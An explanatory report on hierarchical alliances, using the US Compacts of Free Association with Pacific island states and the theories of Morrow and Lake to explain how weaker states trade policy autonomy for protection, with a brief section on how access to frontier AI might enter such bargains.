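# Hierarchical alliances: protection in exchange for autonomy, from the Cold War blocs to AI

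## What a hierarchical alliance is

A hierarchical alliance is a security relationship in which one state protects another and has recognised or enforced control over some of the other's policies. The weaker state keeps its flag, its government and usually its seat at the United Nations, but it no longer decides certain matters alone. Great powers have built such alliances by treaty, pressure and force, often without writing down the terms. The United States did write them down in its Compacts of Free Association with three small Pacific countries, Palau, the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands.

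### The Compacts of Free Association

American forces took the islands from Japan in the Second World War, and from 1947 the United States governed them as part of a United Nations trust territory. Between 1946 and 1958 it conducted 67 nuclear tests at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. In 1978 the three countries chose free association over becoming an American territory or commonwealth. Under this arrangement they govern themselves and leave their defence to the United States. The compacts with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands took effect in 1986 and Palau's in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024).

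Washington owes Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau defence, money and entry. The U.S. Department of State's *Compact of Free Association* (2003), which contains the Marshall Islands text, requires the United States to defend the islands as it defends its own citizens. Islanders may live and work in the United States and volunteer for its armed forces. More than a thousand of them serve, and their own countries have no militaries. The latest renewals, signed in 2023, provide $3.3 billion for Micronesia, $2.3 billion for the Marshall Islands and $889 million for Palau until 2043, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Compacts of Free Association* (2026). A further $634 million for postal services brings the total to about $7.1 billion. The three countries had about 136,000 people at their latest censuses, so the grants and trust fund payments come to roughly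 $2,400 a person each year. In 2022 American money of all kinds made up 31 percent of government revenue in the Marshall Islands and 36 percent in Palau.

In return, the United States holds "full authority and responsibility" for the islands' security and defence. It may bar any third country's military from them, a power known in Washington as the right of strategic denial, and may set up bases on terms that the two governments agree separately. Under what officials call the defence veto, the Marshallese government must refrain from any action that Washington judges incompatible with its defence role. Washington must consult the Marshallese first, and they may take their objections to the US Secretaries of State and Defense in person, but the United States makes the final decision. The 2003 text provides for binding arbitration of disputes about trade, aid or immigration. Disputes under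 the defence title go instead to a joint committee and then back to the two governments.

The islands have considerable freedom outside defence. Under the Government of the Federated States of Micronesia's *The Compact of Free Association* (2003), as under the Marshallese text, Micronesia conducts its own foreign affairs, signs its own treaties and manages its own seas, but has a duty to consult Washington. Between 2013 and 2022 Micronesia took at least $209 million in aid from China, about 15 percent of all the aid it received, while Palau and the Marshall Islands kept formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, although the United States has none. Responsible Statecraft's *US maintains military grip over ‘sovereign’ Pacific island states* therefore overstates US control in practice when it says the three states have handed Washington a veto over their diplomatic relations as well as their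 defence pacts. The claim is stronger as a reading of the law, because Washington decides for itself which diplomatic acts touch on defence.

The aid in the bargain expires and the parties must renegotiate it, whereas most of the security terms have no end date. Under the 2003 terms, a majority of Marshallese voters could end the compact by plebiscite, but if they had voted to leave in its first twenty years, the whole defence title would have stayed in force until those years were over. Even after that title lapsed, the Marshall Islands would have had to refrain from acts that Washington judged incompatible with its defence role. American base rights on Kwajalein, the atoll where the US Army runs a missile test site, last until 2066 under a separate agreement, and the United States can extend them by twenty years.

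### Terms

In this case, the United States is the *protector*, which other writers call the patron or dominant state. Each island country is a *client state*, the weaker, protected party, also called a subordinate state or junior ally. Washington made a separate compact with each of the three countries. Political scientists call a set of separate two-party alliances with the same protector a *hub-and-spoke system*.

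*Sovereignty* is a legal status: the recognised right of a state to govern its own territory and to deal with other states in its own name. *Autonomy* is the freedom to set one's own policy in practice. The Marshall Islands is sovereign, as the compact affirms in its preamble, and has very little autonomy in defence. (Some scholars speak of a client "surrendering sovereignty" where they mean that it has lost autonomy over one field of policy.)

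Palau's constitution restricts nuclear materials. In 1986 its highest court held that three sections of the proposed compact with the United States violated those restrictions, according to a letter from that year in the United Nations trusteeship papers. Palau did not ratify the compact until 1993.

A client's *outside option* is what it can get if it refuses the bargain or leaves it. The better the option, the more a protector has to offer. Aid figures give a rough idea of each country's options. From 2013 to 2022 the United States supplied 65 percent of the foreign aid that went to the Marshall Islands and 61 percent of Micronesia's, but only 22 percent of Palau's. Japan gave Palau more than the United States did, as did the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank together. Palau could therefore replace American money more easily than its neighbours could, though none of those other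 donors guarantees its defence. Individual islanders also have an outside option, which is to emigrate. GAO found that Micronesia's population fell by 26 percent between 2010 and 2023, largely because people left for the United States.

Research on alliances often discusses two fears. One is *entrapment*, which means being drawn into an unwanted conflict by an ally. In November 2023 Palau's Senate voted against the permanent stationing of American Patriot air defence missiles, and the Senate's president argued that the military build-up served American interests and not Palau's. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, takes the opposite view. Asked in April 2026 whether the tie to Washington made Palau more vulnerable, he said it made the country safer and that "presence is deterrence", as PINA's *Palau says partnership with the U.S makes it safer as tensions grow* (2026) reports. Both men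 could be right, because a radar or a missile battery may make war less likely and still make Palau a target if war comes.

The Marshallese text has only a weak safeguard on this point. The United States may not name the Marshall Islands as a party in a formal declaration of war without the islands' consent, and if it does so anyway, islanders keep the right to claim damages. But the United States has not formally declared war since 1942, and an enemy choosing targets would care more about the test site on Kwajalein than about the wording of a declaration.

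*Abandonment* means being left without help by an ally that had promised it. Nobody has attacked the islands since the compacts took effect, so the military promise is untested. The United States has kept its financial promises unevenly. Washington agreed a new aid package with Palau in 2010, but Congress did not fund it in full until 2018. Congress approved the 2023 renewals only in March 2024, so the first year's money arrived as that year was ending. A later GAO audit, also titled *Compacts of Free Association* (September 2026), found that the Department of Veterans Affairs was pursuing only part of the health care in the islands that Congress had authorised for veterans. None of this is abandonment in the military sense, but it shows that a protector's promise passes through a legislature and several agencies before it reaches the client.

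### Hierarchy in an anarchic system

Scholars of international relations describe the world of states as anarchic, meaning that no government stands above states to make and enforce laws for them, as a national government does for its citizens. For a long time, many of them also concluded that every relationship between two states must be anarchic, since nobody had given either state a right to command the other.

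The political scientist David Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, calls this step a fallacy of division, because what holds of a whole need not hold of each part. There is no world government, but the United States has a recognised right to tell the Marshall Islands which countries' warships it may not host. Lake traces the mistake to a narrow, legal view of authority, in which authority comes from an office that an earlier law created. No law creates the office of protector, so on this view no state can hold it. But people also come to accept a ruler through practice, because the ruler provides an order they value. Lake calls this *relational authority*, a right to command that rests on a continuing exchange of order for compliance.

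Lake treats hierarchy as a matter of degree. Suppose everything a client might do is numbered from 1 to *n*. If the protector may rightfully regulate actions 1 to 5 and the client decides the rest, the relationship is a partial hierarchy. The hierarchy deepens if the protector's authority grows to cover actions 1 to 8. If it covers no actions, the two states are in anarchy, and if it covers all *n*, the client has no independent rights left. The count is a simplification, since control over a country's nuclear policy surely matters more than control over its postage. Savage, in *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations*, also measures how much control the client loses within each field.

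Making legitimacy part of the definition is difficult because a client that accepts the protector's right to command may behave exactly like one that obeys out of fear. The phrase "recognised or enforced control" covers both, so a bloc held together by force, like the Warsaw Pact, still counts as a hierarchical alliance. Researchers can then use cases to find out whether consent changes how such a bloc works.

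### From diplomacy to empire

Writers divide the range in different ways. The table sets out a common ordering, from least control to most.

| Form | What the stronger state controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary diplomacy | Nothing by right; it persuades, pays or threatens case by case | Japan's aid to Palau |
| Sphere of influence | Whether the weaker state may ally with a rival great power | The Monroe Doctrine, as an American claim over Latin America |
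| Unequal alliance | Some military matters, such as bases or wartime command, under a treaty of mutual defence | The United States and South Korea |
| Protectorate | Security policy across the board | The United States and the Marshall Islands |
| Informal empire | Parts of domestic government as well, while the weaker state stays legally sovereign | European powers in the late Ottoman Empire |
| Empire | Most or all policy, usually with formal rule over the territory | Britain in colonial Egypt |

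The compacts illustrate these steps. Strategic denial alone would make the islands part of an American sphere of influence. Base rights and a defence guarantee make the relationship an unequal alliance in substance, and the veto over anything that touches defence brings it close to a protectorate. A relationship can also be more hierarchical in one field than in another. The United States has the final say on foreign troops in the Marshall Islands but not on the country's fisheries. Lake therefore uses separate scales for security and economic policy, and reserves the word "empire" for relationships that rank high on both.

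Informal empire is the hardest form to recognise, because nothing on the map changes. Savage gives the example of the Ottoman Administration of Public Debt, in effect a European agency inside the Ottoman state, which at one time controlled roughly 27 percent of Ottoman revenue. The sultan's government remained sovereign in law but could not decide what happened to that money. Scholars use the term *indirect rule* when a protector works through a local government or faction that it keeps in power. Such arrangements can last for decades but can also break down. In Egypt, informal empire met local resistance, and Britain replaced it with colonial rule.

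At the other end of the range, a hierarchy differs from mere influence in that control is regular. Every large country pressures small ones, but for Savage a hierarchy exists only when control is persistent and institutional. A state that simply defers to a patron on some questions does not qualify. Savage calls such a state a "client", which is narrower than the word's usual sense and the opposite of its meaning in this report.

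Unlike all these forms, an alliance of equals has members who owe one another the same things, and none may restrict what the others do. Members of a federation give up powers, but to a common government in which they have a share. Micronesia, for example, is a federation of four states. Its citizens help elect the government in Palikir that binds those states, but they have no vote for the Congress in Washington that funds the compact. A world authority would stand above all states, including the strongest, whereas a protector commands only its own clients and answers to no higher authority.

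### The question about artificial intelligence

Governments have traded protection for control over bases, alliances and nuclear weapons, and artificial intelligence may become part of this exchange. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time. Building and running them takes computing power, or *compute*, mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. Most users have no copy of the model and send requests over the internet to a data centre where the developer or a cloud company runs it. That company can therefore limit or end a foreign user's access, and so can a government with legal power over it.

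A state that leads in AI can thus offer or withhold access to frontier AI. It might be able to promise other states that access, along with security, in return for a say over what AI they develop themselves. The Marshall Islands gave up a defence policy that it had little means to conduct alone. The states that matter most for AI, by contrast, include *middle powers*, countries other than the United States and China with real economic or military weight, and these would be giving up much more.

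## How protection is exchanged for autonomy

Few protectors and clients have set out their terms as fully as those in the Compacts of Free Association, so political scientists have had to infer from states' conduct what each side gives and why it keeps giving it. James Morrow treats an unequal alliance as a trade between states that want different things. David Lake has offered two explanations, an early one based on contracts and a later one based on authority. In all three accounts the client gives up some autonomy for protection, but they differ on what makes the client keep to the bargain.

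### Morrow's trade-off

The Marshall Islands has no army, so its tie to the United States is hard to explain in the usual way, as states pooling their armies against a common threat. That explanation better fits an alliance between two states of similar strength.

Morrow's alternative, in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), starts from two goals of states, security and autonomy. Security is the ability to preserve the parts of the status quo a state likes. Autonomy is "the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo" (quoted in Miyaoka, *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*). This is a more active notion than being left alone to set one's own policy. For example, a naval power gains autonomy in this sense when an ally lends it a harbour from which its ships can reach a new region.

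A powerful state usually has more security than a weak one and more plans abroad. Those plans may require harbours and airfields that the weak state owns and can refuse to lend. Both gain from an exchange if each values what it receives more than what it gives up. Morrow calls an alliance asymmetric when one ally gains security and the other gains autonomy. He defines the term by these benefits rather than by size, though he notes that such allies generally differ in strength as well. The weaker ally may provide military bases or give the stronger one a say over its foreign policy, and sometimes over its domestic policy too.

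Palmer and David's *Multiple goals or deterrence* contrasts Morrow's view with an older theory by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, in which an alliance supplies its members with a collective good. If deterrence protects every member no matter who pays for it, a small ally does best by spending little and letting the large one pay. In Morrow's view, a small ally that spends almost nothing on arms may still be contributing its share by giving up some autonomy.

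### An illustration in numbers

For illustration, suppose a client's welfare is the sum of its security and its autonomy. Alone, it has 3 units of security and 9 of autonomy, for a total of 12. A protector's guarantee would raise its security to 7. If the client gives up *c* units of autonomy in return, its welfare becomes 7 + (9 − *c*), which is at least 12 only if *c* is no more than 4. The client will therefore give up at most 4 units of autonomy for the guarantee.

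Protection adds 4 to the client's security and reduces the protector's payoff by 2, so the alliance creates a gain of 2 whatever the terms. Each unit of autonomy that the client concedes is worth 1 to the protector, so the protector will not accept fewer than 2 units. A deal is possible anywhere between 2 and 4 units, and the size of the concession determines how the two sides divide the gain. The client keeps all of it if it concedes 2 units, and the protector gets all of it if the client concedes 4.

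If the client were stronger, or its neighbourhood safer, so that its own security was 5, it would have 14 alone. Protection would add only 2, so the client would give up at most 2 units of autonomy, and only one deal would be possible. If its own security rose to 6, no deal would be possible.

Suppose instead that the client has its original strength, but a threat from the protector itself reduces its security outside the alliance to 0. Alone it now has 9, and it will concede up to 7 units to be safe. It still compares the offer with its outside option and takes the better of the two, but if it concedes more than 4 units, it ends up worse off than before the threat. The protector's largest possible profit rises from 2 to 5, so it can gain from making the threat whenever doing so uses less than 3 units.

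| Situation | Client's welfare alone | Range of possible concessions | Client's welfare after a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak client, no threat from the protector | 3 + 9 = 12 | 2 to 4 | 12 to 14 |
| Stronger client | 5 + 9 = 14 | 2 only | 14 |
| Weak client, threatened by the protector | 0 + 9 = 9 | 2 to 7 | 9 to 14 |

The same formula thus applies to both consent and coercion. They differ in how the client's outside option became so poor, which may not be clear from the terms of the alliance. A concession of 3 units, for example, could come from a free bargain or from a threat.

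The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that the client doubts the guarantee. If the client thinks there is only an even chance that help would come, its expected security under protection is 5 instead of 7, and it will concede no more than 2. Real concessions also differ in value to the two sides. If each unit is worth 2 to the protector, the protector will accept a single unit, so the range of possible deals widens at the lower end.

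Some concessions also protect the client. Miyaoka points out that American bases in Japan give the United States reach in Asia but also act as a tripwire for Japan, because an attack on Japan would involve American troops at once. If each unit of autonomy conceded this way returned half a unit of security, the client in the first row of the table would concede up to 8 units of autonomy instead of 4. Having many foreign bases is therefore weak evidence that a protector has driven a hard bargain.

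### Whether unequal alliances last longer

Morrow expects asymmetric alliances to outlast alliances of equals. Equals each contribute an army, so when either army grows or shrinks, they have to divide the benefits again and may fail to agree. In an asymmetric alliance, the client mainly contributes something like a harbour, whose value to the protector doesn't depend on the size of the client's army. The client's own benefit comes mostly from the protector's strength. Changes in the client's strength should therefore seldom break the alliance.

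This holds in the numerical example as long as the changes are modest. If the client's own security rises from 3 to 4, a deal at 2 or 3 units survives and only a deal at 4 needs renegotiating. A rise to 6 ends the alliance. Morrow also predicts that an ally will ask for more autonomy if its military power grows, and that its partner will demand more from it if that power declines. So even in Morrow's account, an alliance may last while its terms keep changing.

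He tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. According to *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), he compared how much a state's power changed within a five-year period with the probability that its alliance ended in the same period, and found that changing power made an ending more likely. Leeds and Savun object that this comparison ignores conditions when the allies signed. A client that grew steadily for thirty years might show only a small change in each period, even though by the end it hardly resembled the state that had made the bargain.

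*Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett, 1997) gives Morrow's model better support by testing it against its rivals. It applies a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an alliance still in force will end at a given time, to 207 alliances. Key elements of the trade-off between security and autonomy had the effects that Morrow's model implies, and so did domestic politics. The idea that alliances pool strength did worse, with some support for one prediction but a significant effect in the wrong direction for another variable. Alliances also seemed to become more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, which counts against the view that age alone makes them firm.

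How long an alliance lasts is only a rough measure of its success, because an alliance that its members rewrite on better terms has not failed in the way that a broken one has. Leeds and Savun examined 304 two-party alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 34 percent ended because a member violated the agreement, 25 percent because the allies replaced it with a new one, 16 percent because it had served its purpose, and 11 percent because an outside power conquered a member.

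Leeds and Savun found that alliances were more likely to end early when a member's power or domestic politics changed, when the outside threat changed, or when a member formed a new alliance. The last two findings fit the numerical example well. A smaller threat leaves a client safer alone, and a new ally gives it another source of protection, so in both cases its outside option improves and it will give up less autonomy for its protector's help. The finding on power is harder to reconcile with Morrow's argument, but it applies to alliances in general and does not by itself settle whether a client's growth matters less than a protector's.

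Turney (2017), in *Putting Power on Paper*, adapted Morrow's trade-off to the design of treaties. In two-party treaties from 1815 to 2003, Turney found that unequal partners set up joint institutions more often than partners of similar power, and made them deeper. If alliances existed to pool strength, the pattern should be reversed, since states of similar power have the most to coordinate. Turney argues that the stronger state uses the institutions to project its foreign policy, while the weaker one gains a firmer guarantee.

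Miyaoka uses postwar Japan to make two criticisms of Morrow's model. The first is that the client in the model gives up only autonomy in return for protection, whereas the United States has always wanted military help from its allies too. A Senate resolution of 1948 required them to provide "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", and the security treaty of 1960 repeats the phrase. Japan's contribution has grown a great deal since then. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s. The guidelines it agreed with Washington in 1978 covered an attack on Japan. The 1997 guidelines added crises in the surrounding area, and the 2015 guidelines added an attack on another country.

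The second criticism is that Japan did not regain much autonomy as it grew. The area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's spending on them tended to rise. Miyaoka suggests this is because the alliance took on more tasks, Washington feared it could never recover a base it had given up, and the bases protect Japan. He notes that other scholars have argued that South Korea's growing power encouraged it to reclaim some of the autonomy it had ceded. On this evidence, Morrow's model predicts fairly well what each ally will ask for as power shifts, but it is poor at predicting whether the ally will get it.

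### Contracts and the cost of control

Morrow explains why a client might trade autonomy for security, but says less about why one protector is content with a few bases while another runs its client's government. Lake (1996) addresses this question in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, using the economics of contracts. No agreement can foresee every case, so someone must have the right to decide the cases it leaves open. Economists call this right *residual control*. In an ordinary alliance each state keeps it, and as a relationship moves towards empire, more of it passes to the stronger state. The American defence veto over the Marshall Islands is a written example of such a transfer.

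Two states have a reason to cooperate on defence because protecting them together costs less than protecting each separately. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake observes that much of a protector's spending goes on the ships, aircraft and local bases it needs to reach a region. Once it has paid for these to protect one client, it can protect a second for much less. The United States used its bases in Panama both to supply the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s and to overthrow Panama's own ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989. A protector with several clients in one region can therefore ask each of them to give up less autonomy for the same protection, or offer more protection for the same loss of autonomy.

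But a partner on whom a state relies can also exploit it, which Lake calls *opportunism*. According to Wikisum's *Lake*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the 1996 article, opportunism includes entrapment, abandonment, doing less than one's share, and forcing new terms on an ally once it has become dependent. The expected harm is the probability of such conduct multiplied by the damage it would do. A protector can reduce that harm by taking more control, but it must then spend resources watching the client and either compensating it for what it gives up or forcing it to comply.

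As the degree of hierarchy *h* rises, the expected loss from opportunism, *R*(*h*), falls and the cost of governing the client, *G*(*h*), grows. The protector picks the level of *h* that minimizes *R*(*h*) + *G*(*h*), where a little more control would add as much to *G* as it would take off *R*. A company faces a similar choice when it can buy a part on the open market, sign a long contract with the supplier, or buy the supplier.

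Lake illustrates the theory with Europe after 1945. The United States chose an alliance with Western Europe because those countries depended so heavily on American money and arms that it had little fear of losing them, and ruling them from across an ocean would have meant turning on its own allies. The Soviet Union chose an informal empire in Eastern Europe. Its troops were already there, which made control easy, and it extracted resources from the region until 1956. It also had more reason to fear losing its partners, most of whom feared Moscow more than the West.

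Lake's 1996 article places American relations with Western Europe at the anarchic end of the scale, but his later *Regional hierarchy* describes "the NATO hierarchy", whose supreme commander in Europe is always an American general reporting to the president. It also counts the base rights that Washington obtained in return for military aid under a 1949 law. American officials worried that the Europeans would leave defence to them, but the threat to rearm West Germany, with or without its neighbours' agreement, gave Washington strong leverage. The later description seems better, because Washington could have a great deal of authority over Western Europe's defence without running its governments.

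The contracting theory is hard to test, as noted on Wikisum. The two costs are difficult to measure, and leaders choose based on their estimates of them at the time. Historians can observe the relationship that two states chose but not what the alternatives would have cost, so almost any arrangement can look like the least costly one in hindsight. The European cases show that the theory can explain a contrast, but not that it is true.

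The theory also covers both consent and force. Compensating a client and sending in troops both incur governance costs, and in the theory a protector uses whichever method has the lower costs. A client's opinion of its protector matters only insofar as resentment raises those costs.

### Authority as an exchange

In Lake's second theory, relational authority, the client's opinion matters much more. The protector supplies order, and Lake takes his definition of it from Hedley Bull, a theorist of international society. Order means that people can expect to be safe from violence, to keep what they own, and to see others keep their promises. Once clients regard the commands behind that order as rightful, both sides understand that the protector may make certain demands and that the client has a duty to meet them if it can.

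The exchange also binds the protector, which has to help its clients often enough that they believe they gain from the relationship. Otherwise they will withdraw the recognition on which its authority depends. Yet it should not promise to help in every case, because a client sure of rescue could pick fights and draw its protector into them. Some ambiguity in a guarantee is therefore deliberate, but a nervous client may find it hard to distinguish that ambiguity from the first sign of abandonment.

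Authority of this kind includes a right to punish. Lake stresses that other clients must grant this right, which is "conferred by the ruled, not claimed by the ruler". His examples come from the Organization of American States (OAS). In 1962 it declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against. Two years later it voted for mandatory sanctions on all trade with Cuba except food and medicine. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the OAS created a joint force within days, and a Brazilian took command of it some weeks later. The Latin American contingent never reached 14 percent of the size of the American one, so its value to Washington was political.

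The contracting theory and the authority theory make different predictions about a command that does the client no good. The contracting theory predicts that the client will obey as long as it still benefits from the relationship as a whole, and shirk where it safely can. The authority theory predicts that a client that accepts its protector's authority will sometimes obey because it thinks it ought to. Lake points to the Latin American governments, nearly all of which followed the United States into both world wars. Many had no immediate interest in the fighting and sent few troops or none. He reads their declarations of war as acts of respect, and reports statistical evidence that clients of the United States behave this way more generally.

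### Consent, fear and the lack of alternatives

A government might also have declared war because it feared what Washington would do if it stayed out, or because it had nobody else to sell its exports to. Compliance looks much the same in each case. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* lists three reasons an actor may obey a rule: it fears punishment, it calculates that obedience serves its interests, or it regards the rule as *legitimate*, meaning that it believes it ought to obey. Because legitimacy in this sense depends only on the actor's beliefs, a legitimate rule can still be unjust.

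Hurd notes that fear and self-interest are closely related. When someone else has rigged the choices or attached a threat to one of them, the actor in both explanations weighs losses against gains and reaches the same decision, so a single formula could describe both the free client and the threatened one. That formula does not include legitimacy. Lake claims that legitimacy matters between states, so he needs evidence of something beyond this calculation.

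The objection also applies to Lake's own evidence. He treats a client that has no allies outside its protector's circle as dependent on that protector. If the client makes no effort to find other allies, he infers that it probably regards the protector's influence as necessary and legitimate. But a client might also lack other allies because it was too frightened to look for them, or because it looked and found none. His inference also fails to separate two different judgments, that the protector's influence is necessary and that it is legitimate.

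A protector can also worsen a state's alternatives without threatening anyone. Lake describes how it can offer to side with a client in disputes with the client's neighbours, which gives those neighbours a reason to become clients too. Suppose this lowers a neighbour's own security in the numerical example from 3 to 1. The neighbour will then concede up to 6 units of autonomy, but if it concedes more than 4, it is worse off than if the protector had never come to the region. Its agreement is free in the legal sense, but many people would hesitate to call it consent, and the contracting theory gives no reason to care whether it is.

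Lake replies that authority and force can coexist. Citizens who accept their government's right to tax them still face punishment if they do not pay, but this does not mean the government rules by fear alone. Lake similarly distinguishes legitimate coercion, which enforces commands that clients generally accept, from a purely coercive relationship. He says his evidence concerns more or less discretionary ties, which the client could have refused. Following the political theorist Richard Flathman, he also argues that no ruler can coerce people for long unless most of them agree with the principles the ruler enforces. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he allows that the theory may not fit the Soviet Union's relations with its Eastern European satellites.

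The first part of this reply is right, and it means that evidence of punishment cannot refute the theory on its own. The second part is weaker, because the critics dispute how far a tie is discretionary. The OAS votes show the difficulty, since governments that depended on Washington for trade and aid had reasons to vote with it in 1964 whatever they thought of its authority. Later events are more informative. The OAS lifted its sanctions on Cuba in 1975, at a time when Washington had relaxed its own, but did not follow when the United States tightened its embargo again from 1981. The members could evidently refuse, which makes it somewhat more likely that their earlier support was at least partly willing. Their refusal also means that Washington's recognised right to command did not extend to this demand in the 1980s, if it ever had.

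Better evidence would come from situations in which the motives lead to different conduct, such as when nobody is watching the client. Hurd argues that a client that complies out of fear will disobey then, and that its protector must spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement. For example, if a client has agreed not to build a certain weapon, its conduct at sites that inspectors cannot visit reveals more about its motives than the fact that it signed the agreement. Hurd adds that coercion breeds resentment, so each use of it makes later voluntary compliance less likely.

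The protector may also lose its power to punish, perhaps because it withdraws troops to fight elsewhere, while its protection remains just as valuable. A client that complied out of fear should then stop fairly soon, while one that bargained freely should continue, since its reasons have not changed. In the example, a client that conceded 6 units under threat would now refuse to concede more than 4, but one that freely agreed to 3 could keep the same terms.

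Separating self-interest from legitimacy requires a different change, one that makes the client lose more than it gains by obeying a particular command. The client must also be able to refuse without losing its protection. If it obeys anyway, and other clients support the command although they gain nothing by it, the case for Lake's theory is strong. Arguments between the two governments are also evidence. A client that accepts its protector's authority will tend to dispute whether an order falls within the protector's rights, while one that does not will bargain over what it gets for obeying or quietly evade the order.

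Even these observations can mislead. Hurd warns that self-interest explains nothing unless its limits are clear, because an analyst can always find some hidden benefit to explain compliance. For example, American bases have stayed in Japan for decades while Japan grew stronger. Their value as a tripwire is reason enough for Tokyo to keep them, even if it does not accept an American right to be there. Motives can also change. Hurd expects orders that rest on coercion either to collapse in time or to become more legitimate as their members come to accept some of the practices first imposed by force. A bloc could therefore fail the test in one decade and partly pass it thirty years later.

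## Measuring subordination and its effects

A single case, such as the OAS votes on Cuba, can be explained in several ways, so Lake also looked for patterns across many countries. He built two indices, one for security and one for economic policy, to measure how subordinate each country was to the United States in each year between 1950 and 2000. He had no comparable figures for the Soviet Union or any other protector, so his results concern American clients only.

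### How the security index works

Lake cannot observe authority directly, so he measures conditions that tend to accompany it. The first is the number of American troops per capita in a country. Troops allow the United States to draw the host country into a war, as it did in 1991 by attacking Iraq from Saudi Arabia. They can also restrain the host. The American soldiers near the border between the two Koreas protected the South, but in the early Cold War they also made it harder for the South to provoke the North.

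The second condition is a lack of independent allies, meaning allies that a country does not share with Washington, which leaves it with worse alternatives. Lake divides 1 by the number of these allies, counting the country itself as one. A country with no independent allies therefore scores 1, and a country with three scores 1/4. A country with no formal American alliance scores 0.

To put troops on the same scale, Lake divides each country's figure by the highest one for 1995, Panama's. He then adds the two parts and rescales the total so that the highest score for 1995, again Panama's, equals 1, though scores in other years can exceed 1. The table applies these rules to Panama and three invented countries.

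| Country | Troop score | Alliance score | Security index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panama in 1995 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No American troops, no outside allies | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A quarter of Panama's troops per head, three outside allies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half of Panama's troops per head, no American treaty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

So a country with no American soldiers can score half as much as Panama. Many Latin American states come close to this case because their only alliance is the Rio Pact, a defence treaty they share with the United States. The last row shows a fault that Lake acknowledges. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel were American allies in practice but had no formal alliance, so their scores are too low. The index also omits written powers such as the American defence veto over the Marshall Islands.

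### The economic index

Lake's economic index also has two parts. One is a four-step scale of how closely a country ties its currency to the dollar. Currencies that float freely rank lowest, then those that follow the dollar along a moving path, then those with a fixed dollar rate. Countries that have adopted the dollar or run a currency board, which issues local money only against dollar reserves, rank highest. These countries in effect import American monetary policy.

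The other part is trade dependence. Lake takes a country's trade with the United States as a share of its GDP and subtracts its trade with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, Russia, Britain and France). If trade with the United States equals 30 percent of GDP and trade with the other four equals 10 percent, the result is 20 percent before scaling. Negative results count as zero.

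Canada's top rank on the economic index in 1995 illustrates a difficulty with Lake's reasoning. He argues that a government tacitly accepts American influence if it fails for many years to find other trading partners. But Canada shares a long land border with the United States, the largest economy in the world, and Canadian firms would trade heavily across that border whatever Canadians thought of American authority.

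### What Lake found

*Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007), which introduced the indices, concluded that "subordination pays". Countries in hierarchical relationships with the United States spent significantly less on defence, relative to GDP, than other countries. A client whose protector supplies part of its security can spend the money it saves on something else.

Lake's later work adds three more results. Subordinate countries are more open to trade, especially with other clients of the United States, because both sides follow similar rules and can turn to the same power in a dispute. The United States is more likely to help a subordinate country in an international crisis. Subordinate countries are also more likely to join a war once the United States is in it. Like the earlier result, the first two are benefits to the client, while the third is part of what the client gives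 in return for protection.

Lake also compared whole regions. The United States had the most authority in North America and, for security, in Western Europe, and by 2000 states in both regions had largely stopped preparing for war with one another. In South Asia, the Middle East and Southern Africa, the United States had little or no authority over security, and governments still planned for war with their neighbours. This comparison covers only eight regions, which also differ in wealth and form of government. Lake points out an exception, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which began to manage its members' disputes largely outside American control and made most progress after the United States had withdrawn from Vietnam.

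### How large the effects are

In the online course chapter *Rules and Enforcement*, Miles Williams reran Lake's analysis of defence spending on the same data. Lake had used ordinary linear regression, but Williams chose a model that estimates proportional changes. This suits military budgets better because a few countries spend far more than the rest and some report nothing. Williams also tested whether subordinate countries start fewer militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force against another state.

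| Outcome | Security hierarchy: coefficient (standard error) | Economic hierarchy: coefficient (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence spending as a share of GDP | −1.46 (0.50) | 0.12 (0.24) |
| Starting a dispute in a given year | −0.96 (0.41) | −0.21 (0.20) |

A coefficient of −1.46 means that a one-point rise on the security index multiplies expected defence spending by *e* to the power −1.46, or about 0.23. One point separates a country under no American hierarchy from Panama in 1995. If the first country spends 3 percent of GDP on defence, the model predicts 0.7 percent for an otherwise similar country in Panama's position. For a country that scores 0.5, such as the one in the earlier table with an exclusive alliance and no troops, it predicts about 1.4 percent.

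Given the standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval for a full point runs from a 38 percent to a 91 percent reduction, so the model gives a fairly clear direction but only a rough size.

A one-point rise in security hierarchy multiplies the odds that a country starts a dispute in a given year by about 0.38. A probability of 8 percent, roughly what Williams predicts for countries at the bottom of the index, would fall to about 3 percent. Williams's predictions drop below 1 percent for countries with scores between 2 and 3, but very few countries score that high, so these predictions deserve little weight.

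Economic hierarchy has no clear effect on either outcome, since both estimates are small compared with their standard errors. Lake had found the same for defence spending, and suggested either that he had measured economic hierarchy badly or that economic dependence brings no promise of protection. The second explanation fits the idea of an exchange, because a country does not gain a defender by adopting the dollar. The lack of a clear economic effect also makes it a little less likely that the security result reflects only general closeness to the United States.

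### Cause, region and coercion

These results show that subordination and low defence spending are correlated, but not that one causes the other. The most serious problem, which Lake reports in a footnote, is that the effects of hierarchy usually stop being statistically significant when he controls for region, in effect comparing countries with others in the same part of the world. Most of the evidence therefore comes from differences between regions, such as Latin America's low military budgets and the Middle East's high ones.

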